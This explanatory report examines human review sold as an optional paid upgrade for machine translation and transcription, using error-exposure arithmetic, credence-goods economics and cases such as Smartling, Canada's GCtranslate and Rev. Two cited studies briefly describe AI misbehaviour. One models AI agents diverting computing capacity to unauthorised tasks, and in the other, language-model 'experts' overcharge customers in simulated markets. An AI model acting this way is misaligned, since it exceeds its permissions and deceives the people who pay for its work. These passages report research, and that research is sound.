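# Human review as an optional paid upgrade: effects on review rates, errors and responsibility

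## What it means to sell human review as an option

Under optional paid review, a company delivers machine output unchecked unless the buyer pays extra for a person to check it. Companies sell translations, transcripts, tax help and much else on these terms. For example, the translation company MotaWord puts a machine-translated version of a subscriber's website online at no extra charge. That version stays online uncorrected unless the subscriber orders post-editing, the trade's term for correction by a professional translator. The subscriber orders it from a dashboard and pays by the word. MotaWord's *Post-Editing Solutions for Clear and Consistent Content*, an undated sales page, gives a starting price of $0.06 a word, a 10% discount for subscribers and a usual wait of hours to a day. At that starting price, a subscriber pays $54 to have a 1,000-word page checked.

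Human review sold as an optional upgrade is opt-in, meaning it happens only if the buyer chooses it. The default, what happens if the buyer makes no choice, is no review. Under an opt-out arrangement, review would happen unless the buyer declined it.

The offer is older than the current generation of AI. Microsoft's *Livetranslation.com professional translation service now available* (2008) told users of its free translation site that they could upgrade from an automatic translation to a professional one. It said they would see the cost and turnaround time before paying, and that most jobs would take less than 24 hours. Prices today vary considerably. WPML, a plugin for multilingual WordPress sites, lists freelancers who review a site's automatic translation in one to three days for $0.025 a word.

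Some sellers include human review in the price instead of offering it as an extra. Tomedes' *Human Translation Services* promises that one linguist will translate every project and a second will review it, so customers cannot save money by declining the second review. Tomedes also runs MachineTranslation.com, which sells machine output. Mamane (2026) explains in *The pricing problem we kept hearing about, and what we built instead* that each of its paid plans now includes a human check of up to 2,000 words a month, and customers pay by the word beyond that. This allowance does not cover the median legal or official document that paying users upload, which is about 2,805 words by the company's own count. The AWS marketplace listing for Unbabel, another translation service, describes software that flags low-scoring translations for optional human review, with charges based on the volume of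 text.

Review can also be free but take the user's time. MotaWord's customers may read a translation themselves before publishing it, and a programmer may read code written by an AI agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people engaged more with checking when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

Finally, the law may remove the option to skip human review. US immigration authorities accept a foreign-language document only with a certified English translation, so an applicant cannot submit raw machine output and accept the risk. MotaWord charges $24.50 a page for certified translation in common languages.

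### How many errors reach users

Suppose a service produces V outputs and a share e of them contain an error. The review rate, r, is the share of outputs that a person checks before anyone uses them. The catch rate, c, is the share of errors in reviewed output that the reviewer finds and corrects. If the reviewed items are a random sample, the unreviewed ones carry V·e·(1 − r) errors to users, and the reviewer misses another V·e·r·(1 − c). Adding the two gives the error exposure, the number of machine errors that reach the people who rely on the output:

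V·e·(1 − r·c)

Factory inspectors use a similar measure called "average outgoing quality". ASTM, the standards organisation, defines it as the percentage of defective product that leaves the inspector, which depends on the percentage that arrived defective and the proportion that inspection screened out.

The table takes 100,000 outputs, an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 90%.

| Review rate | Which items get review | Errors caught | Errors reaching users |
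|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 4,500 | 500 |
| 20% | A random fifth | 900 | 4,100 |
| 20% | A fifth with three times the average error rate | 2,700 | 2,300 |
| 0% | None | 0 | 5,000 |

Random review of a fifth of the output removes less than a fifth of the errors. In the third row, the reviewed sample is not random, and exposure falls by almost half at the same review rate. That gain depends on having some signal of where the errors are. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reports tests of AI tools for regulated firms in which all the output of a tool with no confidence signal needed review, compared with 49% for a tool that cited sources and stated its confidence.

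The catch rate also varies. A Quality Magazine article, discussing laboratories that have a reviewer read every outgoing certificate, puts the baseline for routine manual inspection at roughly 0.1% to 1% error per action. A check consists of many actions. If reading one certificate takes fifty of them and slips are independent, the chance of at least one slip is about 5% at the low end of that range and about 40% at the high end. A seller who reports that a person reviewed everything has given the review rate, r, but not the catch rate, c.

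The formula also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a wrong dosage or a clumsy phrase, so the buyer's decision needs a separate calculation.

### When a buyer pays for review

Reviewing one item prevents c·e errors on average. A buyer who is out to minimise their own costs will purchase review when

c·e·(loss borne by the buyer) > price

Review is worthwhile overall, counting everyone the error touches, when

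c·e·(total loss) > price

The gap between the two comes from third-party loss, the part of the harm that falls on someone other than the person who decides whether to buy review. For example, a shop that publishes a mistranslated safety notice may lose a sale, while a customer who follows the notice may suffer greater harm.

If the error rate is 5%, review catches 90% of errors, each error causes a total loss of $10 and review is priced at $0.20 per item, then review prevents $0.45 of loss per item, more than twice its price. A buyer who bears 30% of the loss saves only $0.135 per item and declines, as will any buyer who bears less than about 44%. Review is worth its price whenever the error rate exceeds about 2.2%, but the buyer who bears 30% of the loss will pay for it only when the rate exceeds about 7.4%. Between those two rates, declining review is sensible for the buyer but makes the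 total loss larger than it needs to be.

The same calculation can be applied to MotaWord's $54 page. If one page in twenty contains a serious error and the post-editor catches 90% of these errors, the check is worth its price overall once such an error costs $1,200. For a buyer who bears 30% of the cost, the error would have to cost $4,000 in total. Errors on many web pages would cost less than $1,200, so it is reasonable to leave those pages to machine translation.

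Manufacturers have had a version of this rule for decades. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician of quality control, compared the fraction of defective parts with a tipping point, which Baudin (2017) gives as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. A factory should inspect every part if the fraction is above the tipping point and none if it is below. Papadakis, who supervised inspection in manufacturing, found that practice followed this criterion in the cases he examined, and that several plants never improved their process enough to stop inspecting. He notes that the criterion depends critically on control charts monitoring the process continuously, so that no batch from a bad period reaches the inspector, but a buyer of machine translation has no such chart. A factory also typically pays for both inspection and defective parts, whereas under optional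 paid review, one person can pay for the review and another for the errors.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a reader who can verify, trust or ignore a paper that may be wrong. Verifying is better than trusting only if the expected damage from error exceeds the cost of checking, and better than ignoring only if the expected value of a correct paper exceeds that cost. If checking costs enough, verifying is never strictly the best choice, and readers either trust the paper or ignore it. An expensive review tier may therefore lead some buyers to drop the output instead of using it unchecked, and a count of unreviewed items would miss those buyers.

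*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the split within an organisation, treating the worker's effort separately from the institution's payoff. A worker who hands a task to AI spends effort checking the result, and more effort redoing the task if they find an error. The catch rate depends on how much effort the worker chooses to put into checking. Obvious errors take little effort to find, but deeper ones require recomputation or an expert's opinion.

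### Why buyers may not learn from experience

So far the buyer has known e, c and the loss. In practice someone who buys a translation into Spanish often cannot read Spanish.

Economists call products of this kind credence goods. The buyer does not know which quality they need and may not find out afterwards. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with clothes, which shoppers can judge by inspecting them before purchase, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. Darby and Karni introduced the category in 1973, with repair services as a typical example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, sort the resulting problems into undertreatment (a customer who needs a thorough job gets a cheap one), overtreatment (a customer who needs a cheap job gets a thorough one) and overcharging (a customer pays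 for a thorough job and gets a cheap one).

All three have counterparts in translation. An unchecked translation of a contract may be undertreatment, a paid check of a flawless translation is overtreatment, and a reviewer who bills for a page after only glancing at it is overcharging. But the translation buyer is worse off than the car owner in the standard model, who can at least tell whether the car runs. A mistranslated page looks like any other to the buyer. If a customer abroad misreads it and goes elsewhere, the buyer doesn't find out, and so has no reason to buy review next time.

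Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested a similar decision in *Should I Share this Translation?*. They showed 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish a series of 20 machine translations of COVID-19 guidance and asked whether each was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed bilingual review first. Half were safe, so guessing would score 50%. Participants judged each translation first without help and then with one of four aids. They were right 76.5% of the time with the best aid, a table comparing answers drawn from the source with answers drawn from a back-translation, and 64.7% of the time with highlighted error spans. They were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, which are the ones that benefit from review. Because the researchers planted the errors, the figures don't show how often real translations fail, but they do bear on whether buyers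 would notice when one did.

*What MachineTranslation.com is and why it exists* says that the chief executive of Tomedes, a translation company, started the service after observing that even enterprise clients could not reliably detect a wrong machine translation. Buyers can ask the seller which service they need, but they have reason to be suspicious of the answer. *Beyond words* (Palmer, 2026), which draws on research with translation companies, reports that clients often take a recommendation of better service for self-interest, after which price becomes "the default differentiator". The companies do have an interest in selling human work. Sellers' advice is not always consistent, either. MotaWord's post-editing page suggests raw machine translation for internal pages and post-editing for customer-facing ones, while its price list, *Professional Translation*, describes post-editing as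 best for high-volume internal content.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices alone can keep experts honest under certain conditions, one of which is that buyers can either verify which treatment they received or rely on a liability rule that protects them from an inadequate one. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated such markets with language models as both experts and customers. Under a liability rule, every customer took part, but the experts overcharged unless the researchers had given them an aversion to inequality. When review is a paid option, a buyer who knowingly picked the unchecked version will also find it harder to argue that the seller should have checked.

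### Two readings of the same arrangement

On a reading that favours the sellers, which can be called the targeting reading, charging separately for review sends reviewers to the outputs where a check is worth its cost. Human attention is scarce, and the buyer knows better than anyone whether a text is a lunch menu or a merger agreement. Mamane reports that the median returning free user of MachineTranslation.com translates 12 words, and a law requiring a linguist to review every translation that short would make little sense.

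The shortfall reading starts from the same scarcity and holds that buyers purchase too little review even when they act sensibly, because they do not see many of the errors and others bear many of the losses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating work falls quickly while human time limits the capacity to verify it. Deploying unverified systems then becomes "privately rational", and others carry part of the risk. Theoretical results are mixed, though. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, and finds that more spending on verification does not necessarily raise welfare. When every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the intended effect. A coordinated shift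 of spending from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare in this model.

A falling review rate fits both readings. Suppose machine errors drop from 5% to 1% and buyers respond by cutting review from all items to none. In the example above, exposure doubles from 500 errors to 1,000, but the buyers were right to stop, because each review would now cost $0.20 and prevent only $0.09 of loss. Now suppose errors drop from 5% to 3% while the review rate goes from 20% to zero. Exposure falls from 4,100 errors to 3,000. Better machines explain part of the decline in review, but there is still too little of it, because each review would have prevented $0.27 of loss, more than its $0.20 cost.

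Measuring the errors in output that buyers chose not to have reviewed, and how much harm those errors did and to whom, would help separate the targeting reading from the shortfall reading. If the targeting reading is right, unreviewed items should be mostly low-stakes or mostly correct, and buyers who learn their true error rate should seldom change their minds about review. If the shortfall reading is right, buyers should choose review more often once they see the errors or become liable for them, even if the software makes no more errors than before. Changes in price or in the default option are also informative if the software stayed the same, and experiments on defaults can hold everything else fixed.

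Sellers seldom publish even the share of buyers who choose review. But Mamane writes that MachineTranslation.com is watching whether customers use their free 2,000 words on the few translations with the highest stakes or spread them across everything.

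## Translation sold with and without a human editor

Translation agencies sell machine output at several levels of checking. With raw machine translation, the buyer gets the text as the software produced it. In light post-editing, a translator fixes errors of meaning but leaves clumsy phrasing. In full post-editing, the translator also corrects terminology and style to the standard of human translation. ISO 18587 is the international standard for full post-editing. *What is the cost difference between AI-only and full human verification?* (Tolentino, 2026), a guide from the translation company Straker, describes it as a defined process with a required level of competence, not a quick proofread.

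Agencies usually price this work by the word. All prices below are sellers' own figures. Tolentino's range for post-editing covers general material, with regulated and creative text costing more. The price for human translation comes from GoTranscript's *Translation Services*.

| Service | Source of the price | Price per word | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of a small AI model | Tolentino | $0.000004 | Under 1 cent |
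| Freelance review of an automatic website translation | WPML | $0.025 | $25 |
| Post-editing | Tolentino | $0.03–$0.06 | $30–$60 |
| Post-editing | MotaWord | From $0.06 | $60 |
| Human translation | GoTranscript | From $0.07 | $70 |

The largest increase in price comes from adding any human work. Going from post-editing to human translation may add only about a cent per word. Cheaper AI therefore does little to lower the price of a checked translation. Even if the software were free, post-editing the 1,000 words would still cost $30 to $60.

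Straker's customers can choose to add a human check to their translation. According to Straker's *Human Verification*, the price depends on the languages and the word count, and customers see it when they select the option. Other sellers offer more than one level of human checking. At the top level in Guildhawk's *Managed translation service levels*, a subject expert edits the machine's draft and a second linguist proofreads the result. The level below leaves out the second linguist.

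Product names don't reliably indicate how much of the work a machine did. GoTranscript's *Human Translation Connector API* puts 65.7% of the company's content through full post-editing of machine output and sends the other 34.3% to human translators. The company's general translation page carries the line "100% Done by Humans", although that may describe a different product.

### Smartling sets the default by language

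Smartling, which sells translation software and services, offers a product called AI Translation that it designed to replace post-editing. Customers prepay for a subscription and spend the balance across several services, each of which uses it up at its own rate. Within AI Translation, the target language determines what happens to a text:

- **Tier 1** covers high-resource languages, those with plenty of text to train on. The translation goes straight to publication.
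- **Tier 2** covers a limited group of lower-resource languages. One of Smartling's linguists does a light post-edit before publication. The customer cannot skip this step, and the Tier 2 rate includes it.

Customers may add an internal review step, in which their own staff check the text. Those who want Smartling's linguists to review a Tier 1 language can buy a separate product, AI-Powered Human Translation, which uses the same AI features and carries a "Translation Satisfaction Guarantee".

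Under Smartling's defaults, a company that publishes the same manual in two languages and makes no choice about review may therefore get a human edit in one and none in the other. Software tends to do worse in languages with less training data, and the calculation in the previous section shows that review is worth more when the error rate is higher, so the rule makes some sense. The mandatory edit may also protect customers where they are least likely to have a colleague who can read the translation.

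The value of review also depends on the loss an error would cause, and a text's language is a poor guide to that. A safety instruction and a blog post in the same Tier 1 language both go straight to publication. Smartling's customers can presumably tell such texts apart, and those with a qualified speaker of the language on staff can add their own review step. Others have to realise that they need the human-reviewed product and pay for it.

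### Serious errors in unedited output

In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) measured the errors that remain when no human edits the text. Both work for Welocalize, a translation company that uses the AI post-editing system they tested. In AI post-editing, a language model replaces the human editor. It revises a machine translation using the source text, a style guide and examples of earlier approved translations.

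The researchers compared five systems translating from English into ten languages. They used automatic metrics to score 71,262 segments (sentences or shorter pieces of text, averaging about eight words). Sixty professional translators then assessed a sample of 6,618 segments without knowing which system had produced each translation. They marked each error as neutral, minor, major or critical. The table gives the average number of major and critical errors per segment for four of the systems.

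| Content | Google Translate | DeepL | Language model alone | Google Translate plus AI post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Product/service | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Support | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Medical devices | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

AI post-editing removed about a quarter to a half of the serious errors in Google's output, depending on the content. Gains of that size could justify less human review. But on medical device content, the best system still made more serious errors per segment than the worst system did on any other kind of content. A default based only on language would not account for this difference.

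Languages also differed in how serious their errors were, which a simple ranking from easy to hard would not capture. Korean had few errors in total but a relatively high share of serious ones, and Spanish had the reverse. Nunziatini and Speroni recommend weighting errors by severity when deciding how to handle each language.

At $0.04 a word, an editor costs $0.32 for an eight-word segment. If the editor catches 90% of serious errors, then at the error rates above, checking medical-device text that AI has already post-edited is worth the price once the average serious error causes about $1.60 in losses to everyone affected. For marketing text, the threshold is about $6. Editing regulated text costs more, but even at three times the price, the medical threshold would be under $5.

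Those thresholds are low and should be treated with caution. Many errors that translators consider serious, such as a wrong brand term, harm nobody, and some are on pages that hardly anyone reads. Medical devices made up only 3% of the larger dataset, and the researchers treat results for the smaller categories as a rough indication. Google Translate and DeepL also lacked the style guides and examples that the AI post-editor had. The study counted errors but did not track their effects on patients or customers, so it cannot show how often an error led to harm.

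### Choosing which sentences get an editor

An agency can reduce the cost of review by sending only the doubtful sentences to an editor. Quality estimation software predicts how good each translated sentence is without a human translation to compare it with, and the editor reviews those that score below a confidence threshold the agency sets.

In the workflow that Tolentino recommends, a linguist reads the whole document for context and edits the flagged segments, and the rest is published automatically. Tolentino writes that teams working this way typically verify 10–30% of their content, but this is a vendor's claim, not backed by a survey. Tolentino prices the approach at $800 for a 100,000-word project with a fifth of the words flagged, against $4,000 for checking everything. The $800 covers only the flagged words, though. A linguist who reads the whole document will want to charge for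 reading the other 80,000 words, so the saving is probably smaller.

The share of errors that the software fails to flag is more important. Tolentino gives the cost of checking a fifth of the text but not the number of errors in the rest.

Nunziatini and Speroni's results can be used to estimate how many serious errors one simple selection rule would miss. Welocalize's usual setup reuses old translations when a new sentence resembles one that a translator has handled before. These "fuzzy matches" made up 19% of segments but contained 33% of the serious errors. An editor who checked only the fuzzy matches and caught 90% of the serious errors in them would remove about 30% of all serious errors, and the other 70% would still reach readers. Random checks of the same amount of text would remove 17%.

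Good quality estimation should beat that rule. A seller can demonstrate this by having translators check a random sample of the segments that the software let through. Fluent mistakes are likely to be the hardest to flag. *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) describes a sign, apparently from a security checkpoint, that says in English to put keys and phones "in a bin". The French version says to put them in the garbage. The French is grammatical, and an official who reads only English would have no reason to question it.

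### What industry surveys measure

Figures from translation industry surveys are much higher than Tolentino's 10–30%. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* (2025) summarises a survey of nearly 2,000 translation and localisation professionals, in which 90–98% of those using machine translation or language models do some post-editing. It also cites Slator's market research, in which 84% of language service integrators, a class of large translation providers, had clients who asked for human editing of AI output in the past year.

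The 90–98% counts companies that post-edit any of their jobs, even one in fifty, and the 84% counts integrators with at least some clients who requested human editing. Both figures could be accurate even if people checked only a small fraction of all machine-translated words, so neither is a review rate. GoTranscript's two percentages, which add up to 100%, cover only a service in which a person works on every text, so they exclude buyers who chose raw output elsewhere.

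In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), language companies reported using machine translation in 50% of their projects and independent professionals in 54%. Earlier editions of the survey showed use rising from more than 30% in 2023 to 40% in 2024, according to Lesznyák's *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (2026). Post-editing accounted for 12% of the services that clients requested from language companies in 2022 and 16% in 2023.

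Much of the growth in machine use comes from translators who choose to start from a machine draft. In the 2025 survey, 69% of independent professionals used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58% a year earlier, while the share of projects that clients had already machine-translated stayed at 24%. These translators can still correct the draft, even if they bill the work as "translation", so the gap between machine use and post-editing is not a measure of unreviewed text.

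Quality estimation seems to be less common among these companies than Tolentino's account might suggest. Only 16% told ELIS Research they used quality evaluation tools, down from 28% the year before. Respondents were mainly small and medium-sized European companies and freelancers, and ELIS Research warns that their answers reflect opinion and market mood as well as fact.

All these surveys cover people who work with translation professionally, so they miss much machine translation that those people never see. Suppose a firm sends 100 documents to an agency, which has a person check every one. The next year the firm runs 400 documents through software itself and sends the agency another 60. The agency still reports that it reviews everything it receives, but the review rate across the firm's documents has dropped from 100% to 13%.

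There are signs that some organisations use translation software without anyone checking the output. Half of the language departments in the ELIS survey said they were not the only unit in charge of language in their organisation, and ELIS Research notes that colleagues may be using the technology without consulting them. In the survey that Slator summarises, 43% of freelancers and agencies reported fewer requests from customers, while about three quarters of corporate and public-sector respondents reported stable or growing demand inside their organisations. Some of the work that freelancers and agencies lost may have gone to in-house translators, and some to unchecked software.

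### Canada's Translation Bureau

Canada's federal government has published figures on translation with and without a human editor. Its Translation Bureau charges departments for translations and has also built GCtranslate, an AI tool that public servants can use themselves. CSA Research ranks the Bureau as the tenth-largest language services provider in the world, so it is large enough for the figures to be informative.

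The table compares the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025* with its *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. Both fiscal years end on March 31, and amounts are in Canadian dollars.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words professionals translated for departments and agencies | 262.7 million | 210 million | −20% |
| Revenue of the fund that departments pay into | $166.7 million | $141.6 million | −15% |
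| Translators at year end | 730 | 683 | −6% |

Demand had begun falling before GCtranslate launched in June 2025, so the tool cannot account for the whole drop. Reevely and Hemmadi obtained a Bureau presentation reporting that demand from departments fell 17% in 2023–24, even though public servants were producing more content. The Bureau concluded that they were turning to free internet tools and that some departments were building their own. Justice Canada's tool handled more than 57 million words in its first year.

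GCtranslate also had limited reach in 2025–26. At first, only the Bureau's parent department had it, and Translation Bureau's *GCtranslate* lists five more that joined in September 2025. The government-wide rollout began on April 30, 2026, after the fiscal year had ended, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). So although the figures show a large fall in paid human translation, they cannot show how much of it GCtranslate caused.

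Speed clearly contributed to the fall, and better machine translation may have too. In the Canada School of Public Service's video *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, a senior director on the project, recalls that public servants grew impatient with waiting days or weeks for a translation. They turned to free tools, which were insecure and not trained on Canadian usage, before the government had a tool it considered suitable.

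#### Text that nobody would have paid to translate

GCtranslate had translated about 380 million words by June 30, 2026, most of which would probably otherwise have gone through free internet tools or not been translated. The Bureau's professionals translated about 53 million fewer words for departments in 2025–26 than in the year before. Even if all of that work moved to GCtranslate, it would account for only about a seventh of the tool's total. This comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly, and without the tool the Bureau might have gained work as departments wrote more.

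Toh makes the same point, saying employees use the tool for "things that never even went to the Bureau". Toh also says the tool handled four times the Bureau's annual volume in three months. That cannot be right for the government as a whole, because the tool had translated 142 million words by the time of the talk, less than half of the roughly 325 million the Bureau translated in 2024–25.

The direction of translation provides better evidence. About 7% of the professionals' translations were from French to English, which comes to roughly 15 million of the 210 million words for departments. For GCtranslate the share was 30%, or about 114 million words, which is about seven times as much even allowing for the tool's slightly longer period. Departments had bought very little translation in that direction, perhaps because many French-speaking public servants write in English when they need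 colleagues to understand them. An instant free translation may let them write in French instead. Without raw output, messages between colleagues would often go untranslated, and requiring an editor would have the same effect.

Reevely and Hemmadi report that Justice Canada uses its own machine translation tool for presentation decks and even for written submissions to courts and tribunals, though not for official legal publications. The department acknowledged that the Bureau would otherwise have done some of this work.

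#### A default based on how the text will be used

The Canadian government's rules set a different default from Smartling's. The Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes GCtranslate the default AI tool for translating routine internal text. Departments must have a professional translator review "high-impact" translations, such as those for ministers or the public. The notice strongly recommends reviewing all other translations but doesn't require it.

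In its guidance, the Bureau tells users to review every machine translation carefully. It considers AI translation appropriate for informal emails, Teams messages and minutes of internal meetings, but warns that errors in regulations, Cabinet documents, contracts and health advisories could have serious consequences. Sorting documents this way reflects the potential loss from an error more closely than a rule based on language does. But it relies on busy employees to classify their own documents correctly, when the more serious category means a delay and possibly a bill.

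El-Komos (2026), in *Discover GCtranslate*, told Parks Canada staff that they could request a translator's revision through the tool and typically receive it within one business day. The cost of revision may matter more than this short delay. In 2021–22 the Translation Bureau charged $95 an hour for revision in the official languages and $71 for translation. At those rates, revising a text costs less than translating it from scratch only if the reviser works more than about a third faster than a translator.

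The Bureau's annual figures do not include the number of GCtranslate words that its translators revised, but they show that its current workforce could not have come close to reviewing all of GCtranslate's output. The 380 million words are one and a half times what professionals translated in all languages in 2025–26, including work for Parliament. Bilingual employees may have read some of the output, but most of it probably reached readers without being checked by a translator.

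Antoine Hersberger, an official in the translators' union, told Reevely and Hemmadi that clients who switch to AI tools usually return after a few months, once they discover massive mistakes or omissions. But the number of words translated for departments fell by a fifth the following year, so there was no such return overall. Clients may have stayed away because they never noticed the errors, not because they were satisfied with the quality. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that GCtranslate made many errors in its first six months.

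French speakers bear much of the risk. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) quotes the union's argument that more than 90% of federal translation goes from English to French, so francophones feel any decline in quality. This is a third-party loss, because the errors reach readers rather than the department that saves the fee. The Translation Bureau plans to shed 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations, citing lower demand for traditional translation. A government spokesperson said the final number could change with demand. If departments later decide they need more review, fewer translators may be available to do it.

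### Who answers for an unreviewed error

Sellers' guarantees mainly cover text that a person has checked. Smartling mentions its satisfaction guarantee when describing its human-reviewed product but not when describing AI Translation. GoTranscript promises no critical errors and at most about five minor ones per 10,000 words in work that its translators and editors have handled. Such wording makes it even harder for a buyer of raw output to blame the seller for an error. A satisfaction guarantee also does little for readers who are not the customer.

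Canada's government divides responsibility between its own employees and its translators in a similar way. The Bureau advises public servants to use its services when they want to "guarantee the quality" of a translation. El-Komos reminded Parks Canada staff that they remain responsible for complying with the Official Languages Act when they use GCtranslate. An English-speaking employee who sends out an unreviewed French memo is therefore responsible for a text they may not be able to read.

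## Transcripts and captions sold at a machine price and a human price

The buyer of a transcript can usually read it and check it against the recording, so errors are easier to find than in a translation into a language the buyer doesn't know. Rev, an American transcription company, sells transcripts with or without a human check. It started with human transcription and added a machine option in 2019. Stabley announced the new option to Duke University staff in *New Machine Transcription Option from Rev*, at ten cents a minute. Rev's *Human Transcription Services* now lists machine transcripts at $0.25 a minute and human ones from $1.99, about eight times as much. For a further $1.75 a minute, a second transcriptionist reviews the first one's work.

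| Transcript | Human work | Price per minute | 60-minute recording | Accuracy, according to Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | $0.25 | $15.00 | At least 95% |
| Human | One transcriptionist, working with AI | $1.99 | $119.40 | 99%, guaranteed for clear audio |
| Premium | Review by a second transcriptionist | $3.74 | $224.40 | No separate figure |

Rev reports that it transcribed 93.7 million hours of speech and 759 billion words in 2025, or about 8,100 words an hour. At the stated accuracy, an average hour would have about 405 errors in the machine version and 81 in the human version. If the transcriptionist starts from the machine's draft, they catch 80% of its errors, and the customer pays an extra $104.40 to remove 324 errors, or 32 cents each.

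Many of those errors hardly matter. In automatic podcast transcripts with a 9.2% error rate, researchers at Apple found a rate of only 1.4% when they counted just the errors that affect meaning or readability or misspell a name. If Rev's errors are similar, the check costs roughly $2 per serious error removed, which is cheap for lawsuit evidence but expensive for routine meeting notes.

Customers can also correct the machine's draft themselves in Rev's editor. Someone who spends two hours correcting the transcript of an hour of speech saves about $52 per hour of work, which may appeal more to a student than to a lawyer.

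### How Rev's default and subscriptions favour the machine

Rice (2025) explains in *How to Order Human Transcripts With Rev* that Rev automatically starts an AI transcript when a customer uploads a file. To get a human transcript, the customer must then order one from a menu, for example by selecting "Upgrade to human verified". Human transcripts are harder to get on QualBoard, a market research platform, where customers must ask the support team or their project manager to enable them before ordering (QualBoard, *Ordering Human Transcription*).

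Subscriptions widen the price gap. Rev's *Subscription Plans* lists plans with 45, 5,000, 10,000 or unlimited AI minutes per user per month, but none includes human minutes. Toolradar's *Rev Pricing 2026* (2026) lists the 5,000-minute plan at $29.99 a month, or 36 cents per hour of audio for someone who uses every minute. Rev says the same subscriber gets 3% off human transcription, which lowers the price of an hour to $115.82, more than 300 times as much. Few people record 83 hours a month, but subscribers below the limit pay nothing extra for another machine transcript.

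In 2025 Rev's bundle included 20 hours of AI transcription and the same 3% discount on human work for $14.99 a month. The current plan includes more than four times as much AI transcription for twice the price.

On the page advertising its human service, Rev labels it "RECOMMENDED" and advises choosing it for legal, medical or complex audio. But a customer who uploads files from the dashboard may never see that page.

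Delivering the machine draft first lets the buyer compare a few minutes of it with the recording and pay for a human check only if the draft looks poor. This works well for catching frequent errors but less well for rare, serious ones.

### How many transcripts a person checks

Rev does not publish the share of its 93.7 million hours that a person checked. Machines almost certainly transcribed most of them, because human transcripts of all those hours would have cost customers about $11.2 billion at list price, and listening to each recording once would have occupied about 47,000 people full time. But these figures are consistent with a review rate of either 1% or 10%.

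It is not known whether the review rate fell, and if it did, better software is only one possible explanation. Rev also made extra machine minutes free for many subscribers, and its customers may have changed. *A Note from Our CEO* (Chicola, 2025) describes how a service for journalists and researchers became an "investigative platform" for lawyers and investigators.

Cost may limit how much captioning gets human review. Campus Technology's *Video Captioning on the Rise for Both Social Access and Compliance* (2018) summarises a survey by 3Play Media, which sells human-corrected captions. Cost was the main obstacle to captioning more video, and only 32% of respondents had an annual captioning budget above $10,000. At Rev's current price, $10,000 buys human captions for about 84 hours of video. A university with thousands of hours of lectures may therefore be choosing between automatic captions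 and none.

### Errors by accent and recording quality

Researchers usually measure transcription errors by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The speech technology company AppTek tested 12 freely downloadable systems on about 129 hours of role-played customer service calls (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026, *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*). The speakers had 14 English accents, five of which appear below.

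| Accent | Average of 12 systems | Most accurate system overall |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

The test did not include Rev's own software. If that software's errors vary in a similar way, Rev's flat price per minute makes human review a better deal for some speakers than for others. At the best system's error rates, an hour of speech would contain about 405 errors for a General American speaker and 883 for a Singaporean one, but human review costs the same for both. However, a transcriptionist may also make more mistakes with an unfamiliar accent.

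Poor recordings lead to more errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on speech from a distant microphone while several other people talked. Error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because the software left words out. Rev recommends human transcription for accents and background noise, but its 99% guarantee applies only to clear audio, so it may not cover some of the recordings that most need a person.

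How a product prepares the audio also affects accuracy. Beck and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, had an error rate of 10.7% when people had divided the recordings into short segments and 42.9% when software cut them every 30 seconds. Two companies that use the same model could therefore sell transcripts of very different quality.

Newer systems make fewer errors, but the gap between accents remains. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) found that systems from 2021 to 2025 still did worse on minority English accents than on standard ones. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five systems on 10,036 utterances from African American speakers. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the extra errors associated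 with particular dialect features, such as leaving out "is" in "She happy". A buyer who stops paying for review because the average transcript has improved may still get many errors in the transcripts of some speakers.

### Sentences that nobody said

Speech recognition software sometimes adds fluent text that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text for about 1.4% of the recordings, and 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or false details about a person. After one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer.

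The recordings averaged about ten seconds, so at that rate an hour of speech would contain about five invented passages. A buyer who checked a random five minutes would have about a one in three chance of coming across one, assuming they occur independently.

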